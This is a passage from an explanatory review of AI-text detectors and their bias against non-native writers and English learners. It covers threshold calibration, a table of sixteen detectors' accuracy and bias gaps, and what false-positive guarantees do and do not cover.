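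Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested log-likelihood and log-rank on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, collected from an editing company. Each manuscript came in two versions, before and after a native-speaking editor had revised it, so the author and content stayed the same. Both scores flagged over 99% of both versions, including those from before ChatGPT.

That figure is almost no evidence about non-native writing, because Park and colleagues did not use human texts to set their thresholds. They flagged any text with a log-perplexity below 5.0 or a log-rank below 5.5 (a typical rank of about 245). Judging by Janga and Zhan's results with GPT-2, a log-perplexity threshold of 5.0 would flag nearly every human passage of 200 tokens, whoever wrote it. Park and colleagues warn that their absolute rates depend on the thresholds.

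Editing moved both simple scores slightly towards the machine side, and heavier editing tended to move them further. ChatGPT's changes to the TOEFL essays had the opposite effect, probably because the editors corrected mistakes and awkward phrases, which are hard to predict, while Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for better word choices. If so, learners' plain vocabulary lowers log-perplexity and their mistakes raise it. The writers most at risk of being wrongly flagged would then be those who write simple, correct English, and proofreading may increase their risk.

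The trained classifier MAGE reacted to editing in the other direction. It flagged 19% of the original manuscripts and 8.5% of the edited ones.

### An audit of 16 detectors on student essays

Another weakness of the 2023 study was its small number of essays. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2026) used 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. They classed six of their 16 detectors as training-free and ten as trained. None was raw log-perplexity or log-rank. The closest were the corrected scores Binoculars, *Glimpse* and two versions of Fast-DetectGPT.

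The table covers ten of the 16. The last column is the average score of English learners' essays minus that of other students' essays, so a positive number means learners' essays scored as more machine-like. The AUROCs come from a separate test with machine-written student essays.

| Detector | Type | AUROC | Gap for English learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Glimpse* | Corrected score | 0.95 | +0.047 |
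| Binoculars | Corrected score | 0.91 | +0.010 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | Corrected score | 0.83 | +0.019 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon | Corrected score | 0.71 | −0.003 |
| Ghostbuster | Uses OpenAI models | 0.67 | +0.143 |
| Zippy | Measures compressibility | 0.26 | +0.135 |
| Desklib | Trained | 0.99 | +0.001 |
| BiScope, trained on essays | Trained | 0.81 | +0.016 |
| RADAR | Trained | 0.71 | −0.006 |
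| DeTeCtive, trained on MAGE | Trained | 0.48 | +0.180 |

Five of the six training-free detectors and seven of the ten trained ones scored learners' essays as more machine-like, so neither type was clearly fairer. The gap exceeded 0.05 for only three detectors (Ghostbuster, Zippy and one version of DeTeCtive), and none of these detected machine text well. Across all 16, Stowe and colleagues found a correlation of −0.49 between accuracy and bias, so more accurate detectors tended to be less biased.

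They also used regressions to estimate the effect of being an English learner while holding perplexity and essay length constant. The effect was statistically significant and fairly important for four detectors, two of each type. But holding perplexity constant removes any bias that arises because learners write more predictable text, the cause Liang and colleagues proposed. The regressions therefore can't show whether log-perplexity would be biased against learners.

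Seven detectors were more likely to flag essays by non-White English learners, while only one was more likely to flag those by White English learners. Sample size may explain part of this contrast, because the first group had 9,443 essays and the second had 1,221, and small differences are harder to establish in a small group. For gender and family income, the group flagged more often varied between detectors. Three human experts showed no significant bias, but they were only 45% to 53% accurate, about the same as guessing.

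### What a guarantee on false positives covers

Zhou and colleagues control the false-positive rate in much the same way as Janga and Zhan. They compare a text's score with the scores of human-written reference texts and flag the text if few of the reference texts score as more machine-like. Their score comes from a trained model, but the procedure works with any score, including log-perplexity.

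The reference texts cover eight kinds of writing, including news, legislation and medicine. Human scores differ considerably between kinds, so users say which kind they are checking and the program compares the text only with reference texts of that kind. If they don't know the kind, the program calculates p for all eight and reports the largest, so it is less likely to flag the text.

On new texts of the same eight kinds, false-positive rates ranged from 0.7% for academic writing to 6.7% for news when the target was 5%, and from 0% to 2.7% when the target was 1%. On human texts from RAID, which were not part of the reference collection, the rate was at or below the target at 1% and 5% (0.7% and 5.0%) but exceeded it at 10% (12.7%).

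The proofs guarantee less than these results may suggest. Zhou and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate is controlled as the number of reference texts grows without limit. Janga and Zhan prove that their version controls it for any number of reference texts, but only on average over possible reference collections, so a particular threshold can be off by as much as their sampling experiment showed. Both proofs assume that new human texts come from the same source as the reference texts. Taking the largest of the eight values protects writers of those eight kinds of text, but there is no guarantee for other kinds, such as poems or school essays.

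A false-positive rate guaranteed for a mixed collection of texts may not hold for each part of it. Janga and Zhan's thresholds met the guaranteed rate for their human texts as a whole but flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages. Similarly, if English learners wrote a tenth of a school's essays, the school could flag 8% of theirs and about 0.2% of everyone else's while keeping its overall rate at 1%. Janga and Zhan did not test non-native writing, but they conclude that such groups need their own calibration.

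A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of comparable human texts look at least as machine-like. It is not the chance that a flagged student is innocent, which also depends on how common machine text is and how much of it the test catches. A student's risk of being wrongly flagged also grows with repeated checks. If each of 20 essays had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. It could be much higher for a student whose style is unusually predictable.

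A threshold based on older human writing may also become outdated. Zhou and colleagues used only human writing from before ChatGPT's release, to be sure that no machine had written it. In Park and colleagues' data, unedited manuscripts from 2023 onwards scored slightly more machine-like on both log-likelihood and log-rank than earlier ones. Either people's writing had changed or some writers had used AI, and we can't tell which from the scores. If people now write more predictably, thresholds based on old texts will wrongly flag too many of them. But a school that uses newer essays to set a new threshold can no longer assume that they are free of machine text.
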